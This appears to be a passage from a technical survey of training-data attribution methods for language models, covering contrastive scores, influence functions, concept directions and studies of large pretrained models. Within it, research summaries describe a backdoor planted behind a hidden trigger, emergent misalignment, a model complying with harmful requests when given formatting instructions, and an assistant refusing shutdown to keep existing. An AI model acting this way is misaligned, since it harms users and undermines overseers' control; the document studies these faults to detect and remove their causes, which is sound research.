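A contrastive score is a training example's score for a wrong output minus its score for a corrected version. For example, a small language model trained by Berdoz and colleagues wrote that Mount Everest is the highest point in the Himalayas at 8,948 m, about 100 metres too high. Someone who knows the right height can correct one digit and compute the score. This works because a right answer exists and is known, and because the corrected sentence differs from the model's only in the error.

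Many outputs fail one of these conditions. When a model continues a novel or gives an opinion, there is no single right version. An obscure question may have an answer that nobody knows. If a reply flatters the user throughout, no small edit will fix it.

The corrected output doesn't have to be a good summary, however. Ladhak and colleagues corrected one *New York Times* summary by deleting an author's name that didn't appear in the article, which left the clumsy phrase "Sleeping arrangements article on being bundled up in Arctic winter gear". This is still a good reference because it differs from the erroneous output only in the missing name.

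### Corrections that change too much

Suppose a text gives the wrong height for Everest in "m", and somebody corrects it. In a toy model with three weights, the first weight makes the wrong height more likely, the second makes the right height more likely, and the third makes the model more likely to write "m" instead of "metres". Subtracting the correction's gradient from the error's gives (1, −1, 0) if the correction changes only the height, and (1, −1, 1) if it also changes "m" to "metres".

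| Training passage | Gradient | Score with the careful correction | Score with the loose correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong height of Everest, written with "metres" | (2, 0, −2) | 2 | 0 |
| Correct depth of a lake, written with "m" | (0, 0, 3) | 0 | 3 |

With the loose correction, the harmless passage about a lake ranks first. Removing it would make the model write "metres" more often but would not correct the wrong height.

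Real corrections can have the same problem. In the restaurant data, one of the model's descriptions put a coffee shop in the city centre instead of the riverside area. Ladhak and colleagues corrected the location but also added the word "English", presumably because the model had left out the type of food. The resulting score favours training examples that omit the food as well as those with a wrong location. This may help someone remove both faults, but it does not isolate the cause of either.

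### The number of corrections

A few corrections can be enough. When Ladhak and colleagues gave CEA ten corrections for the Wales-Scotland swap instead of five, its score rose by less than four points, and fifteen or twenty did no better than ten. All of these corrections made the same change, from "Scotland" back to "Wales", which probably explains why the later ones added little. For the more varied invented names in the *New York Times* summaries, the researchers used twenty.

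Each kind of error needs its own corrections, so the main work is recognizing the kinds of error and knowing the right answers. Ladhak and colleagues did not test what happens when corrections are wrong, imprecise or written by another model, and there seems to be no published test of this. The closest evidence comes from preference data.

### Preference pairs

Developers often train chatbots on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label that marks the better one. The chosen answer can serve as a ready-made reference for the rejected one. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used such pairs to find bad labels in the training data of a reward model, which gives each answer a number *r* for its quality. Its loss on a pair is

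$$\ell=-\log\sigma\big(r(\text{chosen})-r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

This loss is the logistic margin loss with rewards in place of log-probabilities. Its gradient is a multiple of the difference between the two answers' reward gradients, so each training example also compares two answers. Content that the two answers share tends to cancel in both the query and the training data.

Min and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers and flipped some of the labels. In one experiment, they flipped the labels of 6.56% of the pairs to favour longer answers, and in another they flipped 4.17% to favour more flattering ones. They then computed each training pair's influence on the loss over a separate set of trusted pairs, and treated pairs that raised this loss as suspected of having flipped labels.

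With trusted pairs, the area under the ROC curve was 0.800 for the length bias and 0.711 for flattery. The best method without trusted pairs used only the reward model's confidence in each label, and scored 0.616 and 0.585. The trusted pairs helped, but the rankings were still far from accurate. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.237 for length and 0.121 for flattery, about three to four times what a random ordering would give.

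As few as 50 trusted pairs were enough, but their content mattered more than their number. Pairs chosen to oppose the bias worked better than the full validation set, and pairs from a different dataset gave an ROC area of only 0.620. This suggests that loose references can remove much of the benefit, although it does not test loose corrections directly.

The retraining results also show how style can get into the score. For the length bias, every trusted pair had a chosen answer shorter than the rejected one. Min and colleagues reversed the labels of the highest-ranked training pairs, trained new reward models, and measured how often these agreed with the human label:

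| Training labels | Pairs where people chose the shorter answer | Pairs where people chose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Biased towards long answers | 49.9% | 44.9% |
| Top 6.56% reversed | 59.4% | 40.8% |
| Top 9.84% reversed | 64.1% | 38.1% |
| Original, without the added bias | 58.5% | 41.8% |

The model trained with 9.84% of the labels reversed favoured short answers more than the model trained on the original labels. Min and colleagues suggest that the extra reversals removed biases already present in the original data. But the score may also have favoured short answers because all the references were short. Together, the two groups of pairs make up the whole validation set, on which even the model trained on the original labels was right only about 49% of the time. That is no better than guessing, so the table is weak evidence that the reward model improved.

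A check of the original data is more convincing. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspect pairs to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs.

The flattery experiment also partly tests references chosen by models. Two language models rated how flattering each answer was, and Min and colleagues used the ratings to select the trusted pairs. The ratings agreed with people's almost as well as people agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.62 between people). However, the same ratings determined which training labels to flip. A mistake in them would affect both the references and the answer key, so the test could not reveal it.

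### An earlier model's answers as references

If a fault appears during training, an earlier checkpoint may still give the right answer. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied such a fault in OLMo 2 7B, which had learned to refuse harmful requests. The model was then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. But after DPO, it often complied with a harmful request if the request included a formatting instruction such as a word limit.

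Their method compares activations instead of gradients:

1. Find prompts that the earlier model refuses and the later model answers. They used 150.
2. Run both answers through the earlier model and average the activations over each answer.
3. Subtract the refusal's activations from the harmful answer's, and average the differences over all the prompts.
4. For each training pair, subtract the rejected answer's activations from the chosen answer's.
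5. Rank the training pairs by the cosine similarity between their differences and the average from step 3.

A refusal and a harmful answer differ in much more than one word, so these references are imprecise. Averaging over 150 prompts should cancel many differences in subject, but not differences that always accompany a refusal, such as an apology.

Removing the top 30,000 of about 378,000 training pairs and rerunning DPO reduced the rate of harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs instead reduced it by 78% but slightly lowered mathematics performance. Both changes also made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

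For comparison, Xiao and Aranguri adapted LESS, a gradient method, to DPO and gave it the same 150 prompts, each with a harmful and a harmless answer. They also had a language model rate the toxicity of the training answers. Both alternatives did better than activations when only a few pairs were removed, but worse when 30,000 were removed. Ranking the training data took 12 GPU-hours with activations and 128 with gradients. The experiment shows that existing answers can replace handwritten corrections, but it did not test handwritten ones, so we don't know how much accuracy is lost, if any.

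In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels used a similar calculation to predict changes in a whole model. They predicted how DPO would change Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's values from activation differences on the preference pairs alone, with a rank correlation of 0.741. This supports using the pairs to estimate a dataset's effect, but does not test the ranking of individual examples.

### Grading the model's own answers

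When no reference exists, a model's better answers can stand in for one. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, sampled ten answers to each of 44 unrelated questions, and had another model grade the answers from 0 (harmful) to 9. In simplified form, the query gradient for one question is

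$$g=\sum_{j}(\bar s-s_j)\,\nabla\log p(y_j)$$

where *s* is an answer's grade and *s̄* is the average grade for that question. The weights add up to zero, so any gradient that all the answers share cancels. With two answers graded 2 and 8, the weights are 3 and −3, and the result is three times an ordinary contrast.

This works only if the model sometimes answers well. If all ten answers to a question get the same grade, every weight is zero and the question contributes nothing. The score also reflects traits that tend to accompany good grades, such as caution or length.

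Paulo and colleagues removed a fifth of the training data, chosen in different ways, and retrained the model 12 times for each choice. The model trained on all the data gave harmful answers about 45% of the time, and removing a random fifth barely changed this. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing the examples that WildGuard rated most harmful had no significant effect, so the influence scores were not just measuring how harmful each example looked.

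They also split the ranking into tenths and trained a separate model on each. Compared with training on a random tenth, training on the top tenth raised the harmful-answer rate by about 20 percentage points, and training on the bottom tenth lowered it by about 20. The rate mostly fell from one tenth to the next, so the scores were informative across the whole ranking. The scores also worked best on the model that had produced them, as expected if they reflect that model's training.

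In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, by contrast, the query was the average log-probability of 300 examples of the desired behaviour, with nothing subtracted, and deleting high-ranking examples had no reliable effect. The subtraction in Paulo and colleagues' method may explain part of the difference in results. But they also removed 20% of the data instead of 2.5%, and all their training examples gave bad advice. Their main experiments did not include an uncentred version of the same score, so they do not show how much the subtraction contributed.

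### Directions inside the model

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the query's log-probability with the strength of a concept inside the model. They choose a direction *v* in the activations of one layer. It may come from a linear probe, which separates texts with a trait from texts without it. It may also be a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. The score is

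$$\text{score}(z)=-\nabla_\theta\big(v^{\top}a(q)\big)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

where *a*(*q*) are the activations on the query. A positive score means that giving the training example more weight would strengthen the concept. Nobody has to correct the query, but a probe still needs examples with and without the trait, so the contrast has moved to an earlier step. The method also still needs query texts. Kowal and colleagues used the model's own answers that a judge had rated as showing the trait most strongly.

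In one query, a model's answer about revenge also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech laws. The most influential groups of training examples concerned legal terms, tax relief and food under an ordinary influence function, but oppression, conspiracy theories and crime under Concept Influence, which uses a direction. Comparing the answer with a corrected version that kept the unrelated content would also cancel out that content.

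For the main tests, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong mathematics. They ranked the examples by influence on an "evil" trait or on flattery, removed the top or bottom of the ranking, and retrained. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions for both traits. In the insecure-code experiment, the model trained on all the data had an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while one trained on only the most influential examples scored about 10. The ordinary influence functions had no reference output, so these tests do not show whether a concept direction is better than a contrastive score.

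### Faster versions and their limits

Concept Influence itself is no faster than an influence function. On 1,000 training examples it took 1,170 seconds, compared with 1,161. The savings come from two simpler scores that use no gradients:

- Projection Difference runs the training answer and the model's own answer to the same prompt through the model, and measures how much further the training answer lies along *v*. It took 142 seconds.
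- Vector Filter measures only how far the training answer lies along *v*. It took 57 seconds, which is 20.4 times as fast as an influence function.

Vector Filter and Projection Difference can rank the same two training answers in opposite orders. Suppose the first training answer has a value of 3 along the direction and the model's own answer already has 2.9. Vector Filter scores the training answer 3, but Projection Difference scores it 0.1 because the model would learn little new from it. If the second training answer has a value of 2 and the model's own answer has 0, both methods score the training answer 2.

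Kowal and colleagues describe both as first-order approximations of Concept Influence, but the derivation makes large simplifications. It replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, and does the same with a matrix that describes how weight changes from the training text carry over to the query. This second replacement may be least accurate when the training text and the query are very different. The derivation also replaces a gradient with a difference in activations because the two should point in similar directions.

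The results fit this explanation. The fast scores did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. For flattery, Projection Difference was sometimes the best method. But on the mathematics data, Vector Filter sometimes failed to find any of the harmful examples. Kowal and colleagues therefore recommend gradients when the training and test domains differ a lot, and the fast scores when the domains are close. The fast scores also work on the base model, so they can help screen data before fine-tuning.

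On OpenAssistant, a real collection of conversations, fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the data raised its ability score from 38 to 67 and its evil score, which runs to 100, from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same ability score and an evil score of 0.8. This is promising, though there was little harm to remove.

*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that probes, language-model judges and variants of Goodfire's method often did worse than random removal when used to filter broad behaviours out of fine-tuning data. Success on datasets built around one fault may therefore not carry over to ordinary data on many subjects.

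### Only the output

An investigator who has only the model's output can still ask which training examples affect that output as a whole. Bidirectional gradient optimization addresses this question by training one copy of the model towards the generated text and another away from it.

Berdoz and colleagues tested this on two GPT-2-style models, one trained on Wikipedia summaries and one on a small set of books. They trained each model for one extra step on the top-ranked passages and measured how much the probability of the generated text changed, in either direction. The table gives the average change as a percentage of the original probability. Gecko is a general text-similarity model.

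| Method | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 20 | Books, top 1 | Books, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.6 | 8.9 | 42.9 | 42.8 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 68.3 | 75.7 | 104.4 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 10.3 | 61.7 | 60.6 |
| Gecko | 43.5 | 14.5 | 127.5 | 258.5 |
| Bidirectional | 133.8 | 76.7 | 98.3 | 470.7 |

The bidirectional method did best with 20 passages, but BM25 or Gecko did better with one passage. Using both directions worked better than using either alone. With three Wikipedia passages, the change was 101.2% using both, compared with 83.4% using only the copy trained away from the text and 22.5% using only the copy trained towards it.

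This test suits the method because both ignore the direction of the effect, so a passage that makes the text much less likely counts as a success. The books model is also so sensitive that one random passage changes the text's probability by 43%. Retraining is a better check. For four generated texts, Berdoz and colleagues removed the method's top 20, 50 or 100 passages and retrained the books model. The loss on the text rose more than when BM25, TrackStar or Gecko chose the passages to remove, which suggests that the method had found real proponents. Four texts are too few to show how reliably it does so.

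For the sentence about Everest, the method would probably find passages about mountains and the Himalayas, but it cannot identify the ones that made the model write 8,948. Each new text also requires two passes over the training data, so searching a large corpus would take a lot of compute.

### No query

Self-influence is the score of a training example for itself:

$$\text{self-influence}(z)=\nabla L(z)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

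An example's self-influence is the square of the denominator in the relative score from *RelatIF*. A high value means the model's fit to the example depends heavily on having trained on it. Koh and Liang used self-influence to decide which training labels a person should check first.

For the numbers 1, 2 and 6, whose mean is 3, the gradients are 2, 1 and −3 and the curvature is 1, so the self-influence scores are 4, 1 and 9. The 6 has the highest score, but its score would be the same whether it was a typing error or a correct but rare value.

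Errors that many examples share are harder to find. If the model has learned the shared pattern well, each example has a small gradient and therefore low self-influence.

Other methods use what changed during training. Kowal and colleagues trained a 33-million-parameter story model to produce hostile text after a hidden trigger. They used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to find features that appeared only after this training, then computed Concept Influence for those features. This recovered the responsible examples with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946, without using knowledge of the trigger. But the planted behaviour was very different from ordinary stories, so faults that arise naturally may be harder to find.

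Xiao and Aranguri compared how the earlier and later OLMo models answered random prompts, and grouped prompts and training pairs with similar activation differences. One group showed the increase in harmful answers. Another group of prompts also showed this increase, but matched training pairs that taught the model to refuse. Grouping can therefore suggest a behaviour to investigate, but a person still has to read the examples and then test the suspected cause.

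### Choosing a score

The table matches each starting point with a suitable score.

| What the investigator knows | Suitable score | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A corrected output | Contrastive score | The cause of the error, if the correction also changes style or content |
| Good and bad answers to the same prompts | Contrast weighted by grades, or a comparison with preference pairs | Faults present in every answer; it may also mistake length or tone for quality |
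| Several examples of a behaviour, but no good answers | Concept Influence, if a suitable direction is available; otherwise average influence on the examples | Parts of the behaviour that the direction does not capture; with average influence, the effect of deletion may be unreliable |
| Only the output | Normalized influence score, or bidirectional optimization for a small corpus | Which examples caused one particular detail; the bidirectional score also mixes proponents with opponents |
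| Nothing about the fault | Self-influence for unusual examples, or grouping if an earlier checkpoint exists | Errors that many examples share, with self-influence; rare behaviours that the sampled prompts do not trigger, with grouping |

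## Observations of large pretrained models

For models too large to retrain repeatedly, researchers usually compute attribution scores once and look for what the highest-scoring documents have in common. This lets them study realistic models and corpora, and they may find patterns that nobody thought to test for.

Researchers cannot confirm that the documents caused the output just by reading them, but they can run some checks. They can choose an output whose source they know, compare the rankings for different queries, or score invented documents that differ in one respect.

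### Searching for influential passages

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues searched the pretraining data of four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. To limit the computation, they either scored only the 10,000 passages with the most word overlap with the query or processed many queries in one pass over the data.

Grosse and colleagues call the shared pass query batching. It works only if all the query gradients fit in memory at once, so after applying the curvature correction, they approximated each layer's query gradient by the product of two thin matrices of rank 32. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this takes 64,000 numbers instead of a million. The scores hardly changed, and hundreds of queries could share a pass.

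Grosse and colleagues scanned at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens, only part of the corpus. From the distribution of the highest scores, they estimated that for most queries, about 5 million random passages would contain ten as influential as the top ten from the word-overlap search. The scan was therefore large enough to find passages as influential as those from the word-overlap search for most queries, but they think it probably missed even more influential ones.

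The scores were small. A score of 1 is a prediction that one extra copy of a passage would raise the log-probability of the whole output by 1. On the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and no passage reached 1 for any of the eight queries plotted. On the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence. Typical outputs therefore seem to depend on a great many passages, and deleting the few highest-scoring ones would probably change little.

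### More abstract matches in larger models

In one query, an AI assistant refuses to be shut down and says it would like to continue existing and learning. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top passages mostly shared words with this answer. One was about a coalition government that had "no right to continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, asks why its crew has to leave. The next passage described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert.

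The contrast was similar for a word problem about selling clips. A top passage for the smallest model was a legal text about the clips on an elevator cable, while one for the largest was a step-by-step calculation of an average. The influence of English passages on queries in other languages also grew with model size. Grosse and colleagues translated two queries into Korean and Turkish and scored the English passages that had ranked highest for the originals. In the smallest model, these passages had almost no influence on the translations.

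The translation result is more convincing because it doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the passages. The displayed examples look tidier than the raw rankings because Grosse and colleagues left out passages whose influence came from only a handful of tokens. Such passages often seemed irrelevant, but the researchers do not know whether they were errors or real influences. They also compared EK-FAC with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) only on models of up to 810 million parameters, so the accuracy of the scores for the 52-billion-parameter model is less certain.

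Many of the queries were answers from a fine-tuned assistant that was larger than any of the four models. The scores concern how likely the pretrained models were to produce those answers and do not explain why the assistant gave them.

Grosse and colleagues checked the method on six queries with a known answer, each containing a famous quotation such as the Gettysburg Address. The top passages always included the quoted words. They found no comparable copying behind the assistant's ordinary answers. When the assistant played a power-seeking AI, the top passages for the largest model were nearly all articles about the dangers of AI, which suggests that the model was imitating them. The researchers could not rule out that the model was planning, because if it had learned an ability from very many passages, perhaps none of them would rank near the top.

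### Sensitivity to word order

In the most controlled experiment, Grosse and colleagues used invented facts. They took the query that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff and wrote training passages that stated this in different ways. Passages that gave the office before the name had high influence scores, even when the wording changed, but those that gave the name first scored much lower. Deleting the office from the name-first passages barely changed their scores, so their remaining influence seemed to come from the name alone.

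The same effect appeared in translation. For a query that translates English into Mandarin, a passage with English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations scored 0.116. Putting the Mandarin first lowered the score to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

A likely explanation is that a model uses its lower layers to process words it has already read and its upper layers to predict the next ones. A passage that begins with "Zorald Pfaff" mainly changes how the lower layers represent the name, but answering the query requires the upper layers to predict it. However, the experiment measured scores near the final parameters, and the model never trained on the invented passages. Over many training steps, a model might still learn to connect the two orders.

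### Procedures and facts

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used EK-FAC to study whether models solve simple mathematics problems by recalling the answers. The study scored 5 million pretraining documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) for two Cohere models, using 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each model. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or linear equations. The table shows how often the answer appeared in the top 500 documents, or 0.01% of the sample.

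| Questions | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

A shortage of answers in the sample does not fully explain the low figures for reasoning. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found documents outside the top 500 that contained at least one step of the solution. The top documents more often showed how to do the calculation. Code or a formula for finding a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one.

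A document that scored highly for one slope question also tended to score highly for others with different numbers. Most factual questions showed no such correlation, nor did most control questions, which looked like the mathematics questions but required no reasoning. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures they could apply to new numbers.

The choice of query probably explains part of the contrast. The scores covered the whole written solution, including the reasoning steps. For (7 − 4) × 7, the model's answer is mostly phrases such as "let's evaluate the expression inside the parentheses", with the final 21 a small part. A document with similar explanations can therefore score highly whatever numbers it contains. Comparing the solution with a copy that differs only in the final number would show more directly where the number came from.

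Documents from StackExchange, question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming content, appeared about ten times as often near the top of the reasoning rankings as in the pretraining data, but they were also overrepresented at the bottom, among the documents with the most negative influence. The result therefore does not show that adding more code would improve reasoning.

Ruis and colleagues tested their method by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model for reasoning and reading comprehension, then repeating the fine-tuning with some examples removed. Removing the examples selected with EK-FAC lowered accuracy more than removing random examples or those chosen by gradient similarity. This supports the method, but nobody has repeated the pretraining without the documents about slopes, and Ruis and colleagues describe their findings as "evidence, and not proof". The sample may also have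 missed rare documents that mattered more, although they consider this unlikely.

### Stating a fact and changing a prediction

Chang and colleagues searched a whole pretraining corpus instead of a sample. BM25 found more passages that state a fact, but one extra training step on TrackStar's passages had more effect on the prediction. BM25 sometimes retrieves the wrong passages, but a separate experiment makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation for the difference. The experiment applied the same test to each method's top ten results from 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences labeled with the facts they state.

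| Sentences | Facts with a correct sentence in the top ten | Average change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as stating the fact | – | +0.52% |
| BM25 | 77.3% | +0.41% |
| Gecko | 79.4% | +0.31% |
| TRAK | 0.1% | −0.02% |
| Gradient product | 11.4% | +0.35% |
| Gradient cosine | 35.8% | +0.65% |
| TrackStar | 49.6% | +0.90% |

Even sentences that definitely stated the fact had less effect than TrackStar's selections. Finding text that states a fact is therefore a different goal from finding text that affects the model, at least when the effect is measured with a single step at the end of training.

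Many of TrackStar's other selections could support a guess at the answer. Of its top passages from the full corpus, 62% contained at least part of the answer. For the question of where Alemayehu Shumye died, one passage was a comment about a song by Alemayehu Eshete. The comment mentioned Addis Ababa, the correct answer, and the model may have guessed the city from the first name. In their tests with a filtered corpus, Sindlinger and colleagues found similar passages that named only one entity.

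When influence is measured after a model has learned a fact well, the passages that originally taught the fact can rank low and have little effect in the one-step test, because their gradients are now small. Some results were noise. For example, the top passage for the city where Cadillac was founded was an advertisement for a podcast about comics.

Chang and colleagues also searched for the sources of about 1,600 wrong answers. For 28.5% of them, TrackStar's top ten passages included one that supported the answer, often because the answer was also correct. For example, the model's answer for Ricky Gervais was "actor", while the answer key had "comedian". Most of the other passages matched only part of the question or answer. Many wrong answers may be guesses based on loosely related text, so there may be no false statement to delete.

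The TRAK row also shows that a small test can greatly overstate a method's performance. Mean reciprocal rank averages 1 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence, so a perfect ranking scores 1. Chang and colleagues' version of TRAK scored 0.401 with only 300 distractors per fact, but 0.001 with all 19.6 million sentences.

### From a fine-tuned model to its pretraining data

The assistants that people use have gone through fine-tuning, which can weaken or preserve what pretraining taught. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, extend the influence function to both phases. They assume that fine-tuning minimizes its loss plus a penalty for moving away from the pretrained parameters,

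$$L_{ft}(\theta)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_{pt}\rVert^2$$

where θ_pt are the pretrained parameters and θ_ft the fine-tuned ones. If a pretraining example shifts the starting point by δ, differentiating this objective at its minimum shows that the end point shifts by α(*H*_ft + α*I*)⁻¹δ. Leaving out the constant α, which does not affect the ranking, the score is

$$\text{score}(z,q)=\nabla L(q,\theta_{ft})^{\top}(H_{ft}+\alpha I)^{-1}H_{pt}^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta_{pt})$$

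With one weight and α = 1, a fine-tuning curvature of 9 leaves 10% of the original shift, while a curvature of zero leaves all of it. The method therefore gives less credit to pretraining examples that shift the weights in directions where the fine-tuning curvature is high. Ruis and colleagues used a simpler version that omits the fine-tuning curvature.

The actual fine-tuning did not include the penalty. To justify assuming it, Bao and colleagues showed that, for two pairs of models, the parameter vector had moved by at most 8% of its original length. This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't test how much of each shift survives fine-tuning. They set α to at most 0.0001, so a direction with curvature 0.01 would keep only about 1% of its shift. A short fine-tuning run might preserve far more.

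On BLOOMZ-560m, a fine-tuned model with 560 million parameters, the two-stage score was better than both BM25 and an influence function that used only the fine-tuned model at finding sentences that state a fact, when damping was 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁸. With damping of 10⁻⁴, the gradient-based methods gave similar results. Even the best version was far from perfect, and the experiment did not measure whether the sentences affected the model.

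Attribution scores can be hard to interpret. In one case study, the 3-billion-parameter model dolly-v2-3b generated the false claim that fortune cookies originated in China. The Wikipedia article with the highest score explains that they are not a Chinese tradition and that a similar cookie existed in nineteenth-century Kyoto. The article may have ranked first because it covers the right subject. A contrastive score for "China" against "Japan" could distinguish this topical match from support for the false claim.

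### Small models as substitutes

Grosse and colleagues found that the smallest and largest models had very different top passages for queries about abstract behaviour. This suggests that researchers can't save compute on these queries by ranking documents with a small model and using the ranking for a large one. The difference was smaller for simple facts. When the query was a statement that inflation is often measured by the Consumer Price Index, even the smallest model's top passages often contained the answer. Chang and colleagues found that with larger models and longer training, TrackStar's results included more passages that state the queried fact.

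*From Reweighting to Rewriting* reports more favourable evidence. The smallest model's rankings were also useful for larger ones, and its top examples overlapped with those of a 7-billion-parameter model far more than the 2.5% expected by chance. But these two models differed in size by a factor of about seven, compared with 64 for those of Grosse and colleagues. A small model is probably a reasonable first filter for behaviour it already shows, but it is a poor guide to behaviour that appears only in larger models.

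### Costs and uses in 2026

Storage limits any search of a full corpus. At four bytes per number, uncompressed gradients for an 8-billion-parameter model and 365 million passages would take up about 12 million terabytes, compared with 87 terabytes for TrackStar's compressed index. With this index, new queries don't require recomputing the training gradients, whereas query batching requires another pass over the data for each new group of queries.

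The newer dattri-LLM library from Liu and colleagues reduces the computation without further approximation. It can store a layer's gradient either as two factors, the activations and output gradients at each token, or as the full matrix. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and a 512-token text, the factors contain about 4.2 million numbers and the matrix 16.8 million. But comparing two texts through their factors requires comparing every token in one with every token in the other, so the full matrix can be faster for long texts. For each layer, the library uses whichever option needs fewer operations.

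On average, dattri-LLM processed 3.2 times as much data per second as the fastest competing library. Its runs on models with up to 110 billion parameters scored only 512 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 262,000 tokens. TrackStar's corpus was roughly 600,000 times as large, so searching a whole pretraining corpus with such a large model would still be an enormous task.

The methods that handle the most data also tend to be less accurate at predicting retraining. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, describe an open-source library from the research organization EleutherAI and compare four methods on a fine-tuned GPT-2, using 400 retrained models:

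| Method | What it uses | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every training step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

TrackStar is at a disadvantage on the LDS because the LDS sums scores that TrackStar has normalized. Still, the low figures are a reason for caution about rankings from pretraining corpora, where more accurate methods are rarely practical. Quirke and colleagues recommend the method closest to MAGIC that time and computing power allow.

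Quirke and colleagues studied dangerous biological knowledge in a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered such material out of its pretraining data. They fine-tuned the model on 130 million tokens, mostly text related to biosecurity, and used MAGIC to score individual tokens for their effect on a biosecurity test. Removing the most influential 10% of tokens and retraining raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. Developers could use such scores to remove dangerous passages while keeping the rest of a document. Because the model was retrained to check the scores, this result has firmer support than those from searches of pretraining data, but retraining was possible only because the training run was short.
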